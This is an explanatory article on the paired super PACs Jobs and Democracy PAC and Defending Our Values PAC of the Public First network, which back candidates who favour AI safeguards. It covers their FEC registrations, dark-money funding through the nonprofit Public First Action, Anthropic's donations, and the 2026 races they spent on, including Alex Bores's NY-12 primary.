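# Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC: The Paired Super PACs of the Public First Network

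## How the two committees were founded and registered

Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC are American political committees that spend money on congressional elections to help candidates who favour safeguards on artificial intelligence. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans. Two former members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set them up in November 2025 as parts of a network called Public First, which also includes the nonprofit Public First Action. They were responding to Leading the Future, a network that AI investors and executives had launched three months earlier to elect candidates friendly to the industry. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI to override state laws, which lawyers call preemption.

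### Super PACs and advocacy nonprofits

Both committees are super PACs. Under the Federal Election Commission's guidance *Registering as a Super PAC*, a super PAC may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, labour unions and other political action committees, but it may not contribute to federal candidates in cash, in kind or through coordinated advertising. It mainly makes independent expenditures, which the commission's archived page *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines as spending that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate, without the cooperation of any candidate, campaign or party. Super PACs date from 2010, when the commission issued advisory opinions to Club for Growth and Commonsense Ten and suggested the statement that such committees now file.

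The ban on cooperation with candidates and parties does not cover other super PACs, so two committees in one network can plan together and pass money to each other.

A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is an advocacy nonprofit. It can lobby, advertise on issues, and do some election work as long as that is not its main activity. Unlike a super PAC, which files regular reports on Form 3X listing its contributors, a 501(c)(4) generally does not disclose its donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) noted that federal election law does not require Public First Action to report its donors publicly. When such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name, but the public usually cannot find out who funded the nonprofit, so this spending is called dark money.

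### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. In its launch release, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group said it had commitments of more than $100 million. Its listed supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. The group planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand nationally in 2026.

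Two consultants run Leading the Future, one with a background in Republican politics and the other in Democratic politics. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, a firm with many Republican clients, and was earlier a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign, Fortune (2025) reported. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. He was also chief spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake put $200 million into backing pro-crypto candidates of either party in the 2024 elections, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted, and Leading the Future set out to use the same method for AI.

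*Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, a post by the blogger danieleth, explains that the advertisements praise or attack candidates over issues voters in the district already care about, such as inflation or healthcare, and rarely argue for the donors' cause. The advertisements are really aimed at other politicians, who learn that their position on crypto or AI determines whether the money supports them or their opponents.

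According to the launch release, super PACs would pay for independent expenditures in primaries and general elections, while 501(c)(4) groups would develop policy, publish scorecards of legislators and organise supporters. Before the end of 2025, the network had a Democratic arm called Think Big, a Republican arm called American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI. The lead super PAC raises money from large donors and gives equal amounts to the two arms. Axios reported transfers of $5 million to each in the first quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported another $10 million to each in the second.

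*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025), a CNN report, describes the network's first two candidate advertisements, which make the reason for separate arms fairly clear. American Mission praised Chris Gober, a lawyer in a Republican primary in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly. Think Big attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator in a Democratic primary in New York City, for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. Political advertisements carry the sponsor's name, so if one committee had paid for both, Bores could have told Democratic voters that the people attacking him were also helping to elect Trump conservatives in Texas, and Gober's rivals could have made the same complaint in reverse. Separate committees weaken that attack, though any reporter can still connect them. They also let a donor who would never knowingly fund the other party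 give to one side only. The arrangement disadvantages voters, who see a name at the end of an advertisement and have little chance of knowing that the same network is courting the other party under another name.

Public First adopted nearly all of Leading the Future's structure. It has a Democratic committee, a Republican committee, a bipartisan super PAC that passes money to both, and a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, with a leader from each party. But Leading the Future's largest known donors give to its lead super PAC, which has to name them, whereas Public First's two party-facing committees get most of their money from the nonprofit.

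### The launch in November 2025

On November 25, 2025, the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that a new 501(c)(4) was about to fund a pair of super PACs, one Democratic and one Republican, and that the organisers planned to raise $50 million. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*, listed three wealthy people who seemed to be involved: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay; and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A representative told Gizmodo that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organisations were funding the effort. The Times also mentioned donors with loose ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and has long worried about dangers from AI.

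Carson and Stewart made their own announcement the same day. A news roundup from the Institute for Family Studies described it as an answer to the technology industry's $100 million. Carson represented an Oklahoma district in the House from 2001 to 2005 and later served as Under Secretary of the Army in the Obama administration. Stewart represented a Utah district from 2013 to 2023 and sat on the House Intelligence Committee.

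Urwin, in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, quoted their press release, which promised support for candidates willing to resist "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". Carson said that polls consistently showed public concern about AI, and described a coalition against "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". Stewart, in a line that danieleth quoted, called for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created". The release was much clearer about its opponents than about policy. The quoted parts get about as specific as "transparency and safeguards", which a legislator of either party could support without committing to any bill.

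The founders divided the work by party. *Public First*, an entry in Citation Needed's tracker of political money, lists Carson as leader of Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart as leader of Defending Our Values PAC. Both also lead the nonprofit.

The Hill's report on the launch, preserved in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*, gave the same $50 million goal as the Times. That was half of what Leading the Future said it already had. About a week later, the blogger danieleth put the planned spending at $50 million to $100 million and thought that half might be enough, because campaign spending has diminishing returns. In a primary, early spending makes a little-known candidate familiar, but it is harder to persuade people who already know the candidate. If both networks could afford the easy gains, the extra $50 million would buy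 less than the first. Danieleth added that politicians had always known the industry might spend heavily, so a well-funded opponent of the industry would surprise them more than the industry's own money did. This forecast came from a sympathetic writer before either committee had backed anyone.

Carson later described the purpose in similar terms, promising in a release that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (quoted in Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

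Gizmodo's writer was less impressed, arguing that a network with a Democratic side and a Republican side was bound to support candidates with "deeply contradictory agendas" before long. That is true of both this network and Leading the Future, because anyone who cares about one issue and wants votes in both parties ends up helping people who disagree about nearly everything else.

### The Form 1 filings

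A group becomes a political committee once it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year, and it then has ten days to register with the FEC on Form 1, the statement of organization. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Statement of organization*) require the treasurer to sign the form and give the committee's name, address and type, any connected organization or affiliated committee, and the person who keeps the books.

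Defending Our Values PAC registered on November 25, 2025, the day of the announcement, according to Citation Needed. Its FEC number is C00928390, sixteen higher than Jobs and Democracy PAC's number, C00928374. These numbers rise as committees register. The network's third super PAC, Public First, registered seventeen days after Defending Our Values PAC and has a number 2,113 higher, an average of roughly 120 new numbers a day. At that rate, Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic committee, almost certainly registered less than a day before Defending Our Values PAC.

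Defending Our Values PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), an amendment of January 30, gives an address in Phoenix, Arizona, and the date November 25, 2025. The FEC lists the committee as independent-expenditure-only and "unauthorized", which means only that no candidate has authorised it to act for a campaign. The form names M'Liss Hadley as both treasurer and custodian of records, and Western Alliance Bank in Phoenix as the committee's bank. The FEC does not let affiliated committees share a bank account, but they may hold separate accounts at the same bank.

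On line 6, Hadley listed two other committees, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First. Federal rules treat committees as affiliated when the same person or group establishes, finances, maintains or controls them, so the network acknowledged with this entry, over a treasurer's signature, that the Republican and Democratic committees are affiliated. The Washington address listed for Public First is the one the super PAC of that name uses in its own reports. The nonprofit has a different address, and its name does not appear on the form.

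The original filing almost certainly did not list Public First as an affiliate, since that super PAC did not register until December 12, more than two weeks later. The filing could have listed Jobs and Democracy PAC. The January amendment does not show which entries were new, because Hadley filled in every line again, although the FEC's instructions ask for only the changes on lines 5 to 9. The same instructions give committees ten days to report any change.

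Defending Our Values PAC amended the form again on August 6, 2026. The treasurer, bank and affiliates stayed the same. The visible additions are a second contact address and a new date on line 2, which Hadley typed as August 6, 2025. That is more than three months before the committee existed, so Hadley presumably meant 2026.

Jobs and Democracy PAC has a different treasurer, Jorge Badillo, and an address in Washington. Both details appear in *Miscellaneous Electronic Submission to the FEC* (Badillo, 2026), a letter of August 5, 2026, about how the committee had recorded a reimbursement. The third super PAC, which is bipartisan, shares a treasurer with the Republican arm and at least a mailing address with the Democratic one. Its report for the second quarter of 2026 lists Hadley as treasurer and gives the same suite on F Street in Washington that Jobs and Democracy PAC uses (Public First,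 2026).

| Super PAC | Supports | FEC number | Registered | Treasurer | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Democrats | C00928374 | Late November 2025 (inferred from its number) | Jorge Badillo | Washington |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Republicans | C00928390 | November 25, 2025 | M'Liss Hadley | Phoenix |
| Public First | Both, through the other two | C00930503 | December 12, 2025 | M'Liss Hadley | Washington |

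Form 1 has no space for strategy or for donors, who are listed only in the later Form 3X reports. It also reveals little about who makes a committee's decisions, because the treasurer is responsible for the books and filings and need not have any say over which candidates the committee supports. Neither Carson nor Stewart is named on either of the Defending Our Values forms, and the word "Republican" appears only in the printed text of a box for party committees. The founders announced to the press that the two committees would be divided by party, but the registration does not bind either committee to that division.

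### Three things called Public First

The name causes a good deal of confusion, because people use it for a nonprofit, a super PAC and the whole network.

At the launch, "Public First" usually meant the nonprofit. Gizmodo and Urwin both use that name for the new 501(c)(4), while the FEC's *Public First Action Inc* page lists it as Public First Action. The page classes it as a filer of electioneering communications, which are broadcast advertisements that mention a federal candidate shortly before an election but do not necessarily urge a vote. Unlike a super PAC, the nonprofit does not publish a list of its contributors.

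The super PAC called Public First registered later, on December 12, according to Citation Needed. Articles from launch week that mention a super PAC named "Public First", such as danieleth's, must mean the network or the nonprofit, because this committee had not yet registered. Citation Needed calls the committee the network's lead super PAC, which fairly describes its place in the structure but is misleading about its activity. It raises money, much of it from employees of AI companies, and passes most of it on. As of December 2, 2026, a month after the midterm elections, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed that it had made no independent expenditures.

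## How money reaches the two committees

Donors can give directly to Jobs and Democracy PAC or Defending Our Values PAC. They can also give to the Public First super PAC, whose managers pass the money on, or to the nonprofit Public First Action, which gives to all three super PACs. Super PACs must report the name, address, employer and occupation of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year, but that rule does not apply to people who give to the nonprofit.

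Most of the money came through the nonprofit. The table shows receipts through September 30, 2026, in millions of dollars. The figures come from Transformer's pages on Jobs and Democracy PAC, Defending Our Values PAC and the Public First super PAC. These pages are part of a tracker that links each donor to an FEC filing.

| Source of money | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Defending Our Values PAC | Public First (super PAC) |
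|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action (nonprofit) | 15.40 | 7.94 | 1.00 |
| Public First (super PAC) | 4.05 | 0.30 | – |
| Individuals | 0.24 | 0.16 | 3.91 |
| Refunds, gifts in kind, rounding | 1.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Total | 20.74 | 8.41 | 4.91 |

Public First Action supplied 74 percent of the Democratic committee's receipts and 94 percent of the Republican committee's. The Democratic committee took in about two and a half times as much as the Republican one, whereas Leading the Future splits its money evenly. The Public First super PAC favoured the Democratic side by more than thirteen to one.

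Individuals gave the two committees just under $400,000 directly. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave $100,000 to each. Todor Markov of Meta Superintelligence Labs gave $50,000 to each. Girish Sastry, who is self-employed, gave $75,000 to the Democratic committee only.

The donations that Transformer lists for Jobs and Democracy PAC add up to about $19.7 million, roughly $1 million less than the committee's $20.74 million total. Refunds, which the total includes, probably explain nearly all of the gap. In the committee's August letter to the FEC, *Response to Request for Additional Information*, Badillo explained that a vendor had refunded a digital advertising purchase and that the committee had recorded the refund as a receipt. The vendor was Bryson Gillette, the committee's main advertising firm, and receipts from it had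 reached $979,408 by the end of March.

According to Citation Needed, Public First Action gave the three super PACs $5.5 million between February 17 and February 24, just before the early March primaries in Texas and North Carolina. The committees did not report those gifts until their quarterly filings in mid-April. Until then, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the three super PACs had disclosed $3.48 million in election spending but only one gift from the nonprofit, of $50,000. Voters in those primaries could find out that Defending Our Values PAC had paid for an advertisement, but they had almost no way to find out who had funded the PAC.

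### The super PAC's second quarter

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for April through June is the clearest example of money passing through the network, because it lists the donor and date of every large gift. The super PAC started the quarter with $445,842 and raised $3,410,150. It spent $62,442 on accounting, consultants, lawyers and card fees, and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

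| Date | Money in | To Jobs and Democracy PAC |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | $1,000,000 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | |
| May 22 | | $750,000 |
| May 26 | | $150,000 |
| June 3 | | $400,000 |
| June 8 | $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $400,000 from Jan Leike, both of Anthropic | |
| June 10 | $250,000 each from Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind | |
| June 11 | $500,000 from Shauna Kravec of Anthropic | |
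| June 12 | | $2,000,000 |

Two later gifts of $5,000, from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and $250 in small donations make up the rest.

The first three transfers totaled $1.3 million, more than the super PAC's opening balance, so at least $850,000 of Amodei's gift must have gone to Jobs and Democracy PAC. After June 3 the super PAC had less than $100,000 left, so nearly all of the $2 million it sent on June 12 came from five people who had given in the previous four days.

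Jobs and Democracy PAC reported the same $3.3 million as receipts from Public First. Adding up the receipts of all three committees therefore counts that money twice, once when Amodei and the others gave it and once when the super PAC passed it on. The three totals in the table sum to $34.06 million. Subtracting the $4.35 million in transfers between the super PACs leaves $29.7 million, and subtracting refunds leaves about $28.7 million in new money. The nonprofit gave $24.3 million of that (85 percent), and named individuals gave about $4.3 million.

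Even the super PAC's transfers cannot always be traced to an individual donor. In the first quarter, it received $500,300 from individuals, nearly all of it from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and $1 million from the nonprofit Public First Action. According to Axios' figures, it then gave $740,000 to the Democratic committee and the rest of a $1.04 million total to the Republican one. That total is about $540,000 more than individuals had given the super PAC, so at least that much of the nonprofit's money reached the committees through it. The super PAC raised almost nothing between July and September.

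### Line 17

The nonprofit's money is also easy to miss on the forms. Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $5,327,483.90 in receipts for the year through June 3. Only $461,000 of that appears under contributions, with $161,000 from individuals and $300,000 from other political committees. The $300,000 matches the Public First super PAC's transfers. Hadley entered the other $4,866,483.90 on Line 17, "Other Federal Receipts", where the form gives dividends and interest as examples. She entered the nonprofit's $1 million gift to the Public First super PAC on the same line.

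Neither report explains the choice. Line 11(a) of Form 3X, for contributions from "Individuals/Persons Other Than Political Committees", seems a more natural place for a gift from a nonprofit. The committee did not hide the money, since the total includes it. But anyone who looks up only the contributions it reported receiving will find less than a tenth of what it received.

Citation Needed's tracker lists Jobs and Democracy PAC as having raised $2.9 million and spent $16 million. Line 17 does not seem to explain the tracker's very low totals, because the tracker lists $5.1 million for Defending Our Values PAC, which that committee could not have reached without the money on Line 17. For Jobs and Democracy PAC, the $2.9 million equals the nonprofit's first-quarter gifts of $2.65 million plus the direct gifts. The tracker therefore seems to leave out transfers from the Public First super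 PAC, which sensibly avoids counting them twice, but also the $12.75 million that the nonprofit gave from April onwards, which is a serious omission. Axios found nearly $10 million of that in the second-quarter filings alone.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic is the nonprofit's only publicly known donor. It announced its first gift, of $20 million, on February 12, 2026. In *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action* (2026), the company wrote that the group would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to organisations on the other side. It mentioned no limit on how Public First Action could use the money.

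Journalists took Anthropic's $20 million gift as election money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it as help in the fight against Leading the Future, and Transformer has acknowledged making the same assumption in its early coverage. In April an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections", but only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars federal contractors from making political contributions. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier reports. Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped the network, since politicians would take it more seriously if they believed a very rich company stood behind it, whether or not the money could ever pay for an advertisement about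 them.

On July 21 Anthropic gave another $20 million. In *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (2026), it stated explicitly that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. This restriction is broader than the federal limit the spokesperson had described. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called Public First Action a lobbying organisation, which fits the restriction better than the February headlines did.

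The restriction may still allow advertisements that praise a politician. Public First Action ran advertisements telling voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him about AI safeguards. As Transformer pointed out, such an advertisement does not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, because it does not tell anyone how to vote. Presumably, it can still help Gottheimer with voters. Public First Action has not said whose money paid for the advertisements.

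### Who paid for the nonprofit's transfers

If Public First Action could not spend Anthropic's gift on elections, the money it sent to the super PACs must have come from other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* drew this conclusion in April, when the transfers totaled $5.5 million, and attributed at least that amount to undisclosed donors. By September 30 the transfers had more than quadrupled to $24.3 million, with $15.40 million going to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.94 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to the Public First super PAC.

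The inference holds only if the nonprofit kept to the restriction and had enough other money. It probably did have enough, if its own announcements are right. In February, Carson told the New York Times that the group had raised nearly $50 million. According to Axios, the network put the total at more than $80 million on June 30, including $20 million from the previous ten days, and a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first gift. Anthropic's July gift would bring the total to about $100 million. Subtracting the company's $40 million and the $4.3 million that individuals gave to the super PACs leaves roughly $56 million from unnamed donors, more than twice what the nonprofit passed on. No public filing confirms the fundraising totals. The unnamed donors could include people who gave openly to the super PACs, or other Anthropic employees.

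A restricted gift can still free other money for elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from ordinary donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on campaigns. If a company then gives it $10 million for education only, the nonprofit can use that gift for education and spend all $20 million on campaigns, which doubles its campaign budget without violating the restriction.

Tax law makes the effect stronger. Lawyers usually interpret the limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work as less than half of its spending, so every dollar spent on education allows nearly another dollar for elections. Assume that Public First Action spent all the money it received and that transfers to super PACs count as election work. It could then have put almost $28 million into elections with only the $56 million from other donors, or about $48 million with Anthropic's $40 million added. It actually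 put in $24.3 million, so it did not need Anthropic's money to stay within the limit. Without that money, however, other donors would have had to pay for at least $24.3 million of non-election work.

It is unclear whether the gift freed other money for the two committees. The nonprofit's large transfers began five days after Anthropic's announcement, as one would expect if the gift had loosened its budget. But primaries were also two weeks away, and a group that meant to spend on them would have had to move its money then even without the gift. Settling the question would require the nonprofit's budget from before the gift, and it has not published one. The restriction keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of the two committees, but the gift may still have left them with more to spend.

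### Secrecy

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer called it ironic that such a group was sending millions from anonymous donors to super PACs, but allowed that AI transparency and campaign finance transparency have different purposes. AI companies' disclosures help outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous, while campaign disclosures make corruption harder and help voters see who is trying to influence them. A person could sincerely care about the first and not much about the second. Still, the argument for both is that outsiders should not have to take a powerful organisation's word for what it is doing, and the network has not explained why that argument should not apply to its own donors.

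Public First Action has said little in reply. It declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was working to "elevate the American public's call for AI safeguards" in an election that its opponents were trying to buy. That statement does not address the complaint. Cohen, who gave his $500,000 openly, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, as Transformer agreed, but in April Public First Action was the only AI advocacy nonprofit among those Transformer examined that was funding super PACs.

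Leading the Future discloses more about its donors. All $25 million that its lead super PAC raised in the first quarter came from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, who are named in the filings. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, almost certainly has undisclosed donors, but in that network the super PAC funds the nonprofit. Voters can therefore find out who paid for most of Leading the Future's advertising, but not for most of Public First's.

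Leading the Future also has problems with openness. Transformer noted that Perplexity, a government contractor barred from spending on federal elections, had given $100,000 through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. The Brockmans give in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say that it is staying out of the midterms. In October, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) examined the network's finances for The Intercept. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke FEC disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

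Both networks also publicise totals that outsiders cannot fully check. In April, Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million, but it and its affiliates had disclosed $50 million. A July article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu gave a combined figure of more than $200 million, based on numbers that the groups supplied.

### Anthropic's business interest

Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder and reports that critics suspect the company of promoting policies that would benefit its business. By the network's own totals, Anthropic has given about 40 percent of everything raised, and no other donor is known to have given nearly as much. The company's known connection to the election money is through its employees, who gave the three super PACs about $3.36 million. That is 78 percent of what named individuals gave but only 12 percent of all the new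 money.

In its February announcement, Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit and wrote that good governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It added that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller firms. This is a fair answer to the charge that it wants to burden start-ups with paperwork. It is less convincing about large rivals, because a company that already publishes safety reports would spend less on complying than one that does not. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls on AI chips and measures against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Both policies would hurt Chinese competitors, regardless of their effect on national security.

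Other parts of Anthropic's programme are harder to explain as self-interest. In July the company called for governments to have the power to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world, so it would be among the first companies subject to that power. It may expect to pass tests that its competitors would fail, but then it is betting on being safer than they are, and a company could lobby for its profits in much less risky ways.

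Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes a broader objection, mainly that a few companies with a financial stake in AI are dominating the debate over how to regulate it and drowning out everyone else. The centre, which campaigns for stricter election law, groups Anthropic with OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz's founders and others who have together given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. It calls this "an open effort to elect candidates" who will advance the donors' policies. That description does not fit Anthropic's gifts if the restriction holds. But a $40 million gift for public education about AI policy is still open to the objection about dominating the debate, even if none of the money ever reaches a campaign.

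## Where the money was spent and how those races ended

By December 1, 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $18.49 million on independent expenditures and Defending Our Values PAC had spent $7.88 million, according to Transformer. They spent more than half of the combined money supporting one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. They spent the other $11.3 million supporting twelve candidates and opposing three.

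### How the network chose candidates

In February 2026 Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, announced a questionnaire for candidates running for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* listed the topics: transparency, protection of children, effects on workers, national security risks, whistleblower protections, and the division of AI policy between the federal government and the states. The nonprofit also wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic. That month the network said it would support 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races. The two committees supported 13, all running for Congress.

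Candidates may promise a good deal more on a questionnaire than they will do. The network had much better evidence about Bores, who had already helped get an AI safety law through a state legislature.

The case for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, whom Defending Our Values PAC featured in early advertisements, was narrower. Axios described his relevant position as support for restricting foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. Public First also supports such restrictions, but they mainly constrain companies that sell chips, and a senator can support them without wanting new rules for companies that build AI models.

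Personal ties may also have mattered. Defending Our Values PAC, which Chris Stewart leads, spent nearly $1 million supporting Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Maloy once worked as Stewart's legal counsel and won his House seat after he left it in 2023.

The committees' filings give little indication of how much their advertisements discussed AI, because the treasurers describe each purchase in a word or two, such as "TV Buy" or "Mailers". Some of the network's better-known advertising came from Public First Action itself rather than the committees, including an advertisement in Tennessee that praised Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill on children's online safety.

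### From payment to public record

Once a super PAC has spent $10,000 on independent expenditures in a particular election, it must report them to the FEC within 48 hours of the advertisement appearing. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Both types of report use the same form.

Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a typical example filed on April 24, lists three payments to the advertising firm Bryson Gillette for an ad about Brian Poindexter, a candidate in Ohio's 7th District. The committee paid $18,000 to produce the ad, $57,720 to place it online and $424,280.63 for television time. The report's running total for the election starts at $18,000 and ends at $500,000.63, so these were the committee's first reported payments in the race. They make up 88 percent of what it spent on Poindexter.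 Badillo, the treasurer, certified under penalty of perjury that the spending was independent.

The committee then lists the same payments on Schedule E of its next Form 3X. The two records should match but sometimes don't.

On July 1, 2026, an FEC analyst wrote to Jobs and Democracy PAC about its report for April 1 to June 3, which covered much of the campaign for Bores. The analyst raised three points, and Badillo answered them on August 5 in the PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)*.

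The most serious point was that the committee had filed some of its 48-hour reports late, which Badillo did not dispute. He wrote that the committee had introduced new procedures for its staff and vendors so that information would arrive promptly, which suggests that some of the delay was in getting information from the advertising firms to the committee. He did not say how many reports were late or by how long. Late reports matter most just before a vote, when opponents and journalists still have time to respond to the spending.

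Badillo attributed the other two problems to the FEC's filing software. Someone had donated production services for an advertisement supporting Bob Brooks, a candidate in Pennsylvania. The software recorded the gift as a contribution and an operating cost, so it never appeared on Schedule E, which makes the Schedule E total slightly too low. The software also did not allow the committee to delete the refunded Bryson Gillette purchase from its 24-hour report. The committee changed the amount to zero, but the original amount still appeared on Schedule E, which makes the total too high.

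The FEC's analysts routinely send letters like this one when a report looks incomplete or inconsistent. A letter is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### Jobs and Democracy PAC's races

The amounts below come from Transformer. Most of the November results come from lists published just after the election in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). A dash marks a candidate who is on neither list.

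| Candidate | Race | Position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | House, New York 12th | Support | $15.03 million | Lost the June primary |
| Valerie Foushee | House, North Carolina 4th | Support | $1.62 million | Won the March primary |
| Gabe Evans (Republican) | House, Colorado 8th | Oppose | $599,445 | Lost in November |
| Brian Poindexter | House, Ohio 7th | Support | $570,204 | Won in November |
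| Colin Allred | House, Texas | Support | $399,676 | – |
| Bob Brooks | House, Pennsylvania 7th | Support | $263,250 | Won in November |

Gage's summary of the network's record, "its Democrats won", is true of the November races but leaves out the candidate who received four-fifths of the Democratic committee's money.

Gage also counts Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in San Francisco, among the Democrats the network supported through Jobs and Democracy PAC. But Wiener is not on Transformer's list for either committee, and the network's third super PAC made no independent expenditures. If the network provided the roughly $3.5 million reportedly spent supporting him, the money must have come from the nonprofit.

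Foushee, an incumbent, narrowly beat Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner, in a district so Democratic that the primary practically decides the seat. Because the race was so close, the committee's $1.62 million may have mattered more there than the far larger sum in New York. In Colorado, the committee attacked Evans, a Republican incumbent, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. White notes that Rutinel had another $977,000 of support in his primary from You Can Push Back, a separate super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen.

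### The New York 12th District primary

Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring from a Manhattan seat that Democrats almost never lose, and eight candidates were on the ballot to succeed him. Bores, a state assemblymember, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the act one of the first state AI safety laws in the country. Bores promised to pursue similar rules in Congress.

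Leading the Future made him its top target. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, began attacking him in November 2025, seven months before the vote, and had spent $7.6 million by the last stretch of the campaign, Newsday reported. The final total was more than $8.1 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* described the spending for Bores by groups linked to Anthropic as a response to these attacks. Carson had promised that no official who backed AI safeguards would stand alone, and Bores was the first prominent test. The promise would have been worthless if the network had stayed out, but it also let the network's opponent decide which races the network had to pay for. Leading the Future in effect chose where Jobs and Democracy PAC would spend most of its money, and this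 race was in one of the most expensive advertising markets in the country.

Published figures for spending in support of Bores range from $13 million to $19 million, and the highest include spending by other groups. City & State (2026), citing Politico, put spending by the Anthropic-linked super PACs and a super PAC funded by Larsen at around $18 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put spending by all the super PACs that favour AI safety rules at $19 million.

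The low figures are harder to explain. NOTUS reported roughly $13 million just after the primary, when filings for the last few days may have been missing. But in late October, Sledge reported that the two networks together had spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves about $13.2 million, almost $2 million less than Transformer's $15.03 million. A week later, Stan put the total at about $15 million. Each payment is filed twice, which may explain the gap, since a tally based on the quick reports can differ from one based on Schedule E, especially after amendments and refunds. Bores's share of the committee's spending changes little, from 81 percent with the higher figure to 79 percent with the lower one.

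Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, won on June 23. *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026) reported that in the count at 11:50 that night, Lasher had 40,106 votes (39 percent) and Bores had 35,822 (35 percent). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent about $420 for every vote Bores had in that count.

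Several explanations fit the result, and most have little to do with AI. Lasher had once worked for Nadler and was his chosen successor. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him, and West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* identified Bloomberg as the sole funder of a super PAC supporting Lasher. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been expected to win anyway.

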